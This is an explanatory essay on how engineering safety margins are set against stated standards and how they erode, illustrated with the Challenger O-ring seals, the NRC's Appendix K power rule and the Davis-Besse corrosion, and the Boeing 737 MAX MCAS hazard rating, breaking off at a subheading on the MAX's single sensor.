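# Safety margins in AI deployment: how they are set against stated standards and how they shrink

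## What a safety margin is and how one is lost

A safety margin is the distance between how people run a system and the limit beyond which they judge it unsafe. Engineers leave a margin in bridges, aircraft and reactors because they never know the load, the material or the limit exactly. AI developers have begun to leave one too, for example by testing a model for a dangerous ability some time before they expect it to appear. A margin uses resources or limits performance every day but prevents harm only on rare occasions, so it tends to shrink.

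A stated standard is the level of safety that a law, an engineering rule or a company's own policy commits an operator to. A threshold is a measurable value, or a described capability, that triggers a duty, a restriction or a stop. A safety factor expresses the margin as the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load its users expect to put on it.

A hook that breaks at 300 kg and normally carries 100 kg has a safety factor of 3 and a margin of 200 kg. The owner's stated standard might be that the hook can always bear twice its load, and the threshold might be a scale reading of 150 kg, at which the crew must stop adding weight. If the load rises to 150 kg, the factor on paper is 2 and the owner still meets the standard. But if the supplier then admits that the strength figure may be wrong by 20% either way, the hook may break at 240 kg, which would reduce the factor to 1.6 and the margin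 to 90 kg. More than half of the original margin would be gone, even though the hook is the same and nobody decided to make it less safe.

Part of any margin covers variation, since hooks from the same furnace differ and so do working days. Part covers measurement error in the scale and in the rig that produced the figure of 300 kg. The rest is for kinds of failure nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate how large it should be. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, similarly describes a bridge's safety factor as an allowance for more load than expected, loads nobody knew about, and hidden flaws in the material.

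Safety margins also have drawbacks. A stronger hook is heavier and more expensive, a longer test delays the product, and a launch postponed because of the weather keeps customers waiting. These drawbacks are immediate and measurable, whereas the benefit is an accident that does not happen. A manager who cuts the margin by a tenth will nearly always save money, see no harm, and have what looks like evidence that the tenth was unnecessary.

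### Four routes

A margin can shrink by four routes, and the hook will serve for all of them.

1. Operation moves closer to the limit. The crew hangs 150 kg where it used to hang 100.
2. Someone rewrites the standard. The owner now asks that the hook bear one and a half times its load instead of twice.
3. Someone changes the test. Inspectors used to reject a hook that bent under 300 kg, and now they reject only one that snaps.
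4. Someone grants an exemption. The rule stays in force, and the owner signs a paper that lets this hook, or this week's lifting, go without it.

Outsiders can detect some of these more easily than others. Anyone who reads the scale will notice a heavier load, and exemptions are normally signed and dated. A change of test is harder to spot, because the reported factor can stay at 3 while the hooks get weaker.

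A smaller margin may also be sound if testing has reduced the uncertainty it has to cover. If the owner breaks a hundred hooks and finds that their strength varies by 5% rather than 20%, a hook rated at 253 kg gives the same assured 240 kg as the old one rated at 300 kg.

Feynman reported the terms on which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might make that exchange. The FAA counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, although an engine can run for some time between the first crack and a fracture. That extra time made the true safety factor larger than the 2 in the rule. The FAA was considering giving engine makers credit for it if they analysed the crack growth carefully, with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials.

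NASA took the credit for the shuttle's main engines without meeting those conditions. It started from the FAA's practice, which requires two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time the operator wants certified, but applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. When blades in a fuel pump cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the new limit at 1,375 seconds, even though a crack had already appeared by then. Defenders of the limit replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and that half of this is 1,900, so 1,375 was cautious. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials eventually stopped counting cracks as failures unless a blade broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

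Feynman conceded that the engines might be safe, since three of them had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and no blade had broken off. He objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grow slowly enough. NASA had rewritten the standard and changed the test without first learning enough to justify either change.

### Rasmussen's model of migration

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) tries to explain why margins shrink even in organisations where everyone wants to avoid an accident. Its model is a diagram that shows daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable to staff if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it leads to an accident.

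Two pressures act on the operating point. Management pushes for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for the way of working that takes the least effort to avoid overload. People keep trying out small improvements, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid. Because the two pressures are steady, these random steps add up to movement towards the safety boundary. Campaigns for a "safety culture" push the other way by leading people to perceive the boundary as lying somewhat inside its true position. The strip between the perceived and the true boundary is the error margin.

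The boundaries also differ in how easily people can tell that they are getting close. A firm can see from its accounts that it is near bankruptcy, and tired people know that they are tired. But someone who has used up half of the error margin usually notices only that the work has become quicker.

Rasmussen drew on court reports about industrial disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. He concluded that systematic migration under cost pressure had caused them, rather than a coincidence of independent faults. At Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each looked for savings in their own area. Each relied on defences that somebody else was weakening, and none of them could see the whole. The diagram gives a reason to expect movement towards the boundary, but it has no units, so it can't be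 used to measure how far away the boundary is.

### Normalization of deviance: the Challenger seals

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the same movement from inside the organisation. She called it the normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard as normal. Engineers investigate a sign of danger, find a reason to regard it as tolerable, and record that reason. When the next sign appears, they compare it with the record instead of the original standard.

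Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Cause of the Accident*, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Commission's report (often called the Rogers report, after the Commission's chairman), gives the history of those seals.

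Each booster was a stack of steel cases. At every joint between cases, two rubber O-rings sealed the gap behind a layer of putty. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rubber. NASA's programme rules also required most subsystems to be fail-safe, so that the shuttle could suffer one failure and still end its mission successfully, and the second ring was there for that purpose.

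In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant trouble, and the design stayed the same. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch (1.3 mm). Nobody raised the erosion at the next mission's top-level flight readiness review, where NASA certifies a shuttle for launch.

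By the end of 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, which put it in conflict with the fail-safe rule. NASA headquarters waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two programme officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

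Erosion returned on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed in the laboratory. Marshall therefore recorded that the erosion did not constrain future launches. This raised the acceptable depth of damage from zero to 0.090 inch, about 5% less than the depth at which the laboratory ring had sealed.

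In April 1985, a shuttle flew with a booster nozzle joint whose primary ring never sealed. The gas eroded 0.171 inch of that ring and began to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for each flight that followed, six times in a row before Challenger's last launch. The two higher levels of NASA management apparently did not know about the constraint.

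The phrase Feynman objected to comes from the discussion of that last flight. On a mission in January 1985, erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Its design has failed, even though it is still standing. A safety factor compares what a part can bear with what its designers meant it to bear, and they meant the O-rings to bear no erosion. Any erosion meant that the joint was behaving in a way nobody had planned or understood, so nobody could rule out that the next flight would erode the ring three times as deeply.

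He also criticized the calculation behind the predictions. Thiokol and NASA had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, and the data points ranged from half to twice the curve's values. This scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted quite possible. Doubling the ceiling of 0.090 inch gives 0.180 inch, far beyond the depth at which any ring had sealed in a test.

The size of the claimed factor depended heavily on which figures went into it:

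| Erosion taken as the load | Deepest cut with which a ring still sealed in a test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.090 inch, calculated maximum used in 1984 | 0.095 inch | 1.06 |
| 0.053 inch, worst found in a joint between cases | 0.125 inch (later test) | 2.4 |
| 0.171 inch, found in a nozzle joint in 1985 | 0.125 inch (later test) | 0.7 |

Mulloy gave the Commission the middle ratio, rounded to two and a half. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between cases. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had never been capable of sealing, and that a leak test had missed this because the pressure was too low and putty masked the leak. He said a higher test pressure would fix that. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of gas could reach the rings. In the first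 nine flights, when test pressures were lower, inspectors had found one damaged seal in the joints between cases. After the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had such damage.

### Estimates, pressure and the decision to launch

The argument about margins reflected a disagreement about how dangerous the shuttle was. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little under 1 in 100.

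Twenty-four successful flights did very little to show whether the engineers' estimate of the risk or the managers' was right. If the true risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would still succeed 79% of the time, and even at 1 in 25 they would succeed about 38% of the time. Yet reviewers repeatedly cited past success as grounds for accepting the same risk again.

Both of Rasmussen's pressures affected the shuttle programme. In *Pressures on the System*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained the organisation. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center were working 72 hours a week or more. The Commission thought that commitments to customers may at times have obscured engineering concerns. In its recommendation on the flight rate, reprinted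 in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, it described "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes the evening before the launch. On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past primary rings and left soot behind them. Thiokol's engineers also had bench tests of how well the rubber sprang back. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a telephone conference with NASA, the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

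George Hardy of Marshall said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a temperature limit for the joint on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then agreed that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far and that the second ring would seal if the primary did not, and Thiokol recommended launch.

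Lund said afterwards that the roles had switched that evening. The contractor usually had to show that the motor was ready, but this time he and his colleagues felt they had to prove that it would not work, and they could not. This removed whatever margin remained, because a margin protects people only while doubt counts as a reason to hold back. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Nobody told the launch director or the two senior programme officials above Marshall about the engineers' objections. According to the Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference either. The Commission put the joint temperature at launch at 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous minimum.

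### Hindsight, and objections to Vaughan

Told in this order, the events make the accident seem inevitable, which is a reason for caution. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, sums up the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. But the outcome was less clear the evening before the launch. Participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly later agreed with Feynman that he could not have proved the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the accident.

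Rasmussen himself warned against a related mistake. In normal work nobody follows rules to the letter, and civil servants do so only as a form of strike, so after any accident an investigator will easily find someone who broke a rule. The same problem affects "drift into failure", a later idea that Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces back to his model. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find a series of small concessions. Organisations that made similar concessions and had no disaster seldom get an inquiry, so it is hard to know how often drift ends in an accident. The physical damage to the seals also did not worsen steadily. The deepest erosion ever found in a joint between cases came on the second flight. After that, erosion became more frequent and people became more willing to accept it.

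Vaughan's explanation fits the last evening before the launch, when managers overruled a recommendation that their own engineers had just made, less well than it fits the years in which the record of accepted erosion grew. She argued that the people involved had not knowingly broken rules for the sake of the schedule, and that each decision had looked reasonable within NASA's working culture. Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly, the fiercest opponent of the launch, told the Commission that one of the charts he showed that night also contained the rationale on which he and his colleagues had been willing to keep flying. But several engineers never came to regard the damage as normal. Ray objected from 1977 onwards. Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memorandum that a failure in one of the joints between cases could kill people, and by the end of that year Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager,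 believed that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. These people lacked the authority to act on the danger, and an account that emphasizes shared culture can understate how much the choices of those who had that authority mattered.

The charge of hindsight is easiest to answer with evidence that people had at the time. On 27 January the managers compared temperatures only for the flights with seal damage, and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the flights without damage, it counted three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. All these figures were available before the launch. The Commission also judged that a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 had been detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, although the briefing ended with a recommendation that it was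 safe to continue flying.

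## Nuclear plants: margin given up with evidence and without it

NASA's managers could waive their own rules, but the owner of an American nuclear plant needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In 2000 and 2001 the NRC made two decisions that let owners give up some margin. The first was based on better measurements, and the second partly on an assumption that turned out to be false.

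### Layers of limits

Every reactor's operating licence contains technical specifications, which section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations arranges in layers. The outermost layer consists of safety limits, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) describes as limits on important process variables, such as pressure, that are needed to protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operators must shut it down and cannot restart it without the NRC's authorization (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*).

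Automatic equipment trips the reactor, or shuts it down, at a setting inside the safety limit. Engineers place this setting far enough inside the limit to allow for slow or inaccurate instruments. The limiting conditions for operation are further inside, and they define the minimum equipment and performance a plant must have to keep running. If a required pump breaks, for example, the operators must repair it within a fixed time or shut down the reactor.

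The regulations, as published in the government's online eCFR, require these limits to come from the plant's safety analysis, a set of calculations of how the plant would behave in an accident. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), so the limit in the licence is also 1,325 psi. A change in the analysts' assumptions can therefore move a limit without any change to the plant.

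Section 50.59 lets an owner change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the technical specifications stay the same and the change passes a list of tests. One test, in the current eCFR text, is that the change must not cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already analysed. The older test was whether the change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The staff of the NRC (1999) proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases in risk. Larger changes need a licence amendment, and one test in the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment* is whether the amendment involves "a significant reduction in a margin of safety".

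### The 2% in Appendix K

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump more water into the core, and the owner must show by calculation that it would work. Most owners use a method from Appendix K of the regulations, which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted in January 1974. They had to assume the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power before the break, "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error".

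Operators calculate a reactor's power from the temperature and flow of the water supplied to make steam. Most plants measured the flow with a venturi, a narrow section of pipe in which the pressure drops as the water speeds up. By the late 1990s a company called Caldon was selling a more accurate meter, which times pulses of ultrasound through the water. TXU Electric adopted it at its Comanche Peak plant, and the NRC exempted the plant from the 102% rule.

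Other owners wanted the same exemption, so the NRC rewrote the standard for everyone. Under the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), an owner may assume any power level down to 100% if the remaining measurement error justifies it. The agency gave a commercial reason for the change, saying owners could pursue "small, but cost-beneficial" increases in power.

Under the old rule, the owner of a plant that produces 1,000 MW of electricity at its licensed power analysed an accident starting from the equivalent of 1,020 MW. (The licence limits the reactor's heat, but the percentages are the same.) If a better meter reduces the possible error from 2% to 1%, the owner can apply to run at about 1,010 MW, because 1,010 plus 1% is about 1,020. The gap between licensed and analysed power shrinks from 20 MW to 10 MW, and so does the error it must cover. Over a year of continuous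 running, the extra 10 MW comes to 87,600 megawatt-hours. Even a perfect meter would allow an increase of no more than 20 MW.

The reduction is defensible because the highest power at which the reactor might really be running has not changed. But its typical power has risen by 1%, so an accident would usually start from a slightly worse position. The NRC estimated that a 1% change in power alters the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, by about 15°F (8°C). Experiments since 1974 suggested that the other cautious assumptions in Appendix K overstated that temperature by hundreds of degrees. These assumptions include a 20% addition to a standard estimate of the heat after shutdown and the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment.

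The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that better meters improved safety overall because a reactor would be less likely to exceed the power its owner had analysed. The NRC did not accept this and said that an increase in power might reduce the overall margin, though probably only slightly. The institute also wanted owners of plants whose measurement error turned out to be greater than 2% to be able to offset the additional error against cautious assumptions elsewhere in Appendix K. The NRC rejected this too, and told those owners to correct the problem, for example by reducing power, or to redo the whole analysis with a more realistic method.

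The evidence for why the rule had required 2% was weaker. The NRC searched the record of the original rulemaking and found no derivation of the number. A staff document from April 1973 attributed it to measurement error alone, but the final rule said "such uncertainties as", and nobody could establish who had added those words or why. The NRC concluded that measurement error had been the only reason. It asked the public whether the 2% covered anything else, and neither the institute nor Caldon named another source of error. But both supported the change, as did the four utilities that commented, so their responses were not a severe test of the NRC's conclusion.

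In *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, endorsed the change because owners could show that the uncertainty had fallen. The committee also wanted guidance on how to combine errors in flow and temperature, and on what an uncertainty of "x%" would mean. If it meant that 95% of readings fall within x% of the true value, one reading in twenty would still fall outside. The NRC issued the rule without formal criteria because it preferred to gain experience with applications first. Owners still needed a licence amendment before raising power.

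### Davis-Besse

In 2001, FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. The mechanism that drives the plant's control rods passes through nozzles, which are metal tubes set into the head (the lid) of the reactor's pressure vessel. NRC staff worried about cracks running around such nozzles, because pressure could eject a badly cracked one and let cooling water escape through the hole.

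In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin on these cracks. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the bulletin was the reason for the later inspections at Davis-Besse. The agency advised the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Owners who wanted more time had to explain why their plants would meet the regulations until the inspection.

FirstEnergy planned to run the plant until 31 March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down and sent the order to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the director of the NRC's reactor office concluded that the plant could safely run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took certain precautions, and the agency never issued the order.

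After the shutdown on 16 February, FirstEnergy found three nozzles leaking through lengthwise cracks. One of them had also begun to crack around its circumference. According to GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, a nozzle worked loose during repairs, which led the company to discover a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel of the head on 7 March. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the nozzles and eaten away the metal.

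The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that 165 mm of carbon steel normally protected the top of the vessel, but over an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 cm²) only the head's corrosion-resistant lining remained. This 6.35 mm layer of stainless steel alone held back water at 2,165 psi, and cracks had penetrated up to 40% of its thickness.

To estimate how close the lining had been to failure, Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested eleven discs cut from the vessel of a cancelled plant, most of them with artificial cracks. The tests showed that a cracked lining fails by tearing, which earlier calculations had not accounted for. Using the corrected model, the NRC (2004) estimated that the lining would have failed at 1.2 to 1.5 times the normal operating pressure, with a median of 1.4. Relative to the pressure that opens the relief valve, the median was only 1.2. Feynman's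 objection to the claim about the O-rings applies here too. Nobody had designed the plant to run with a hole in the steel, so these ratios are not safety factors.

The same study estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lining failed, with a median of 5. The estimate depended on expert judgement about how fast the cavity and the cracks were growing. By this estimate, the lining would probably have survived until 31 March, the date FirstEnergy first wanted. The NRC also pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. The extension therefore prolonged people's exposure to an existing hazard by almost seven weeks.

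### The risk estimates

When the NRC's staff agreed to the February date, they estimated that the cracks added about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage, as the NRC (2004) explained in a letter to the GAO. They had started from about 5 in 100,000 for a full year without an inspection and adjusted this for the shorter period. In its draft report, the GAO compared the full-year figure with the NRC's guideline and judged the risk too high. The NRC replied that seven weeks of operation could not carry the same risk as a year.

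That is correct for the total probability of an accident. But if regulators average a temporary risk over a whole year, a reactor can run at ten times the acceptable risk for a tenth of the year and still meet the guideline. The dispute was about whether the threshold should limit the risk at any one time or the total over a year.

Both figures omitted corrosion of the head. The staff understood from FirstEnergy that workers had tried to clean off the boric acid during earlier shutdowns, and leaks onto a clean head do not cause corrosion. The assumption had some support, because six plants of similar design had leaked without any corrosion. But thick deposits had remained on the head at Davis-Besse. An NRC task force later found that FirstEnergy's information was inconsistent with what the task force had identified, and that accurate information in the autumn of 2001 might have led to the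 discovery of the corrosion a few months sooner.

The NRC had also missed earlier signs. A regional branch chief said he did not know inspectors had found boric acid on the head during the 2000 refuelling shutdown. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) summarizes a memorandum in which a senior NRC official acknowledged that the agency's work during that shutdown showed an "institutional failure".

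In September 2004 the NRC (2004) published a preliminary estimate that included the damaged head. It put the added probability of core damage over the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000, about 110 times the earlier full-year figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one also included the risk that debris could have blocked an emergency water intake or damaged pumps. But the damage to the head contributed more than either of those problems. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Reyes (2004), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives 1 in 1,000 as the threshold for the NRC's most serious category of near-accident.

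The estimate was for core damage, not a release of radioactivity. The fuel cladding and the containment building were intact, and no radioactivity escaped.

### The Inspector General's findings and the NRC's reply

Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, reported on the extension in December 2002. His five findings appear in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), by Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman. Bell concluded that the desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had driven the decision "in large part". That desire fit the NRC's goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, but it conflicted with the bulletin's purpose of getting plants at risk inspected promptly.

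Bell also found that the 31 December deadline had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it as a practical date that gave owners five months to prepare. When asked why 31 December was safer than 1 January, the staff had no answer, although the director of the reactor office had said that nobody could assure adequate protection without the inspection. When a deadline is chosen for convenience, people can always argue for one more day.

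Another finding was that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant down, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Robert Lund described a similar reversal at Thiokol on the eve of the Challenger launch.

Meserve replied for the whole Commission that most of the findings were unjustified. He wrote that the bulletin had always allowed owners to argue for a later date, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February. The inspection confirmed the staff's prediction of the size and type of cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about. He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's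 precautions. The staff did not publish a full explanation until December 2002.

Meserve had a good case on the cracks, and Bell had not challenged the staff's technical assessment of them. But the staff's estimate covered only the cracks, and an inspection can reveal other problems. Postponing the inspection also delayed finding anything else wrong with the head. That objection does not depend on hindsight, although the size of the cavity makes it look more obvious than it was in 2001.

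### Who had to prove what

The NRC could refuse in both cases, but doing nothing had different consequences. Under the revised Appendix K, the 2% margin remained until an owner produced evidence about its meter and the NRC approved a new power level. If the evidence was poor or the staff were undecided, the plant stayed at its old power. At Davis-Besse, the reactor was already running and would keep running unless the NRC ordered it to stop. The bulletin put the burden of justification on the owner, but in practice the staff had to defend their deadline.

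The evidence also differed in kind. Engineers could test a flow meter against a known flow. The meter's error was the same uncertainty that the 2% was meant to cover, so measuring it replaced part of the margin. The staff at Davis-Besse had calculations about cracks and experience from similar plants, but no reliable measurement of the condition of the head. The NRC gave up margin there on the assumption that the head was clean.

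### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. A 2026 NRC rulemaking document addresses three of the order's instructions: to set "stringent thresholds" for when the agency may demand design changes during construction, to reconsider how long renewed licences last, and to adopt "data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". These instructions contain no new numerical limits, so their effect on safety margins depends on the thresholds the NRC adopts.

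Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that was in the eCFR by mid-2026, keeps the layered structure. Plants licensed under Part 53 must still have operating limits and limiting conditions for operation.

Requiring data would support the Appendix K change, which was based on measured error. The emphasis on credible risks could be harder to apply to a case like Davis-Besse, where NRC staff in 2001 did not expect such extensive corrosion because the leaks they knew about at similar plants had caused none.

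## Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating that was not updated

Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be, and so how much backup the design needs. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS, flight-control software on its 737 MAX, assuming that pilots would recognize and correct it within seconds. The crews of two aircraft did not manage to, and 346 people died when the planes crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019.

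### How severity sets the permitted probability

The FAA, which certifies American airliners, expects manufacturers to sort failures into four classes. The last column of the table is for an assumed fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Failures at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
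| Major | Reduced control or backup, or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in about 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1 in about 330 years |

If analysts class a catastrophic failure as major, they make the limit 10,000 times looser.

The hazard class also affects how much redundancy the hardware needs. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. That meets the limit for a major failure but is 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If a computer compares two such sensors and acts only when they agree, it will act on a false reading only if both fail in the same hour. That should happen about once in 10 billion hours, provided that nothing, such as ice, disables both together. Manufacturers must also show that no single fault,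 however unlikely, could cause a catastrophic failure.

### What MCAS did, and the change of March 2016

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities judged in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that, without MCAS, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements at high speed.

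MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps hold the nose up or down. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The first version, which Boeing designed for tight turns at high speed, could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the earlier version could.

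The new version of MCAS made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the first version would have reached its limit in a little over two seconds, and a slow pilot would have faced much the same disturbance as a fast one. The new version could keep moving the stabilizer for about nine seconds. Using FAA guidance for test flights, Boeing allowed a pilot one second to recognize a malfunction and three to react, by which time the stabilizer would have moved a little over 1 degree. A pilot who took nine seconds would have to correct more than twice as much.

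Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches, so one false reading could cause repeated movements.

### Why the rating stayed at "major"

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, and it kept that rating after the redesign. Investigators disagree about how much it reconsidered the rating. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) states that pilots repeated the preliminary hazard assessment in a simulator and found no reason to change the rating. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system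 or to analyse single and multiple failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents. These accounts are consistent if Boeing repeated the simulator test but did not redo its analysis of what could trigger MCAS.

The simulator test was too narrow. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier control column and the dropping nose. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to measure the response to the movement, whatever had caused it. But a false angle-of-attack reading would also trigger airspeed and altitude warnings and set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing never tested whether pilots could recognize the stabilizer problem amid these warnings.

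Boeing treated an MCAS malfunction outside the range of normal flight as hazardous, which meant it could happen no more than once in 10 million hours. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a malfunction by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be outside the normal range at the time. This allowed MCAS to malfunction once in 10,000 hours, which is more often than the major rating already allowed, so the stricter hazardous rating added no numerical protection. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA had published the 1 in 1,000 figure to help choose flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

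The pilot reaction time Boeing assumed also had weak support. The panel found no studies behind the FAA's guidance, and the three-second allowance dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A later NASA study found that active airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know in advance which fault they will face.

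Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might take longer than four seconds to react. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had found no record of sharing the documents with the FAA and had not been required to share them. The slow response was a reason to test more pilots before relying on a four-second reaction, although one case does not establish how long most pilots would take.

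### One sensor, and a missing warning

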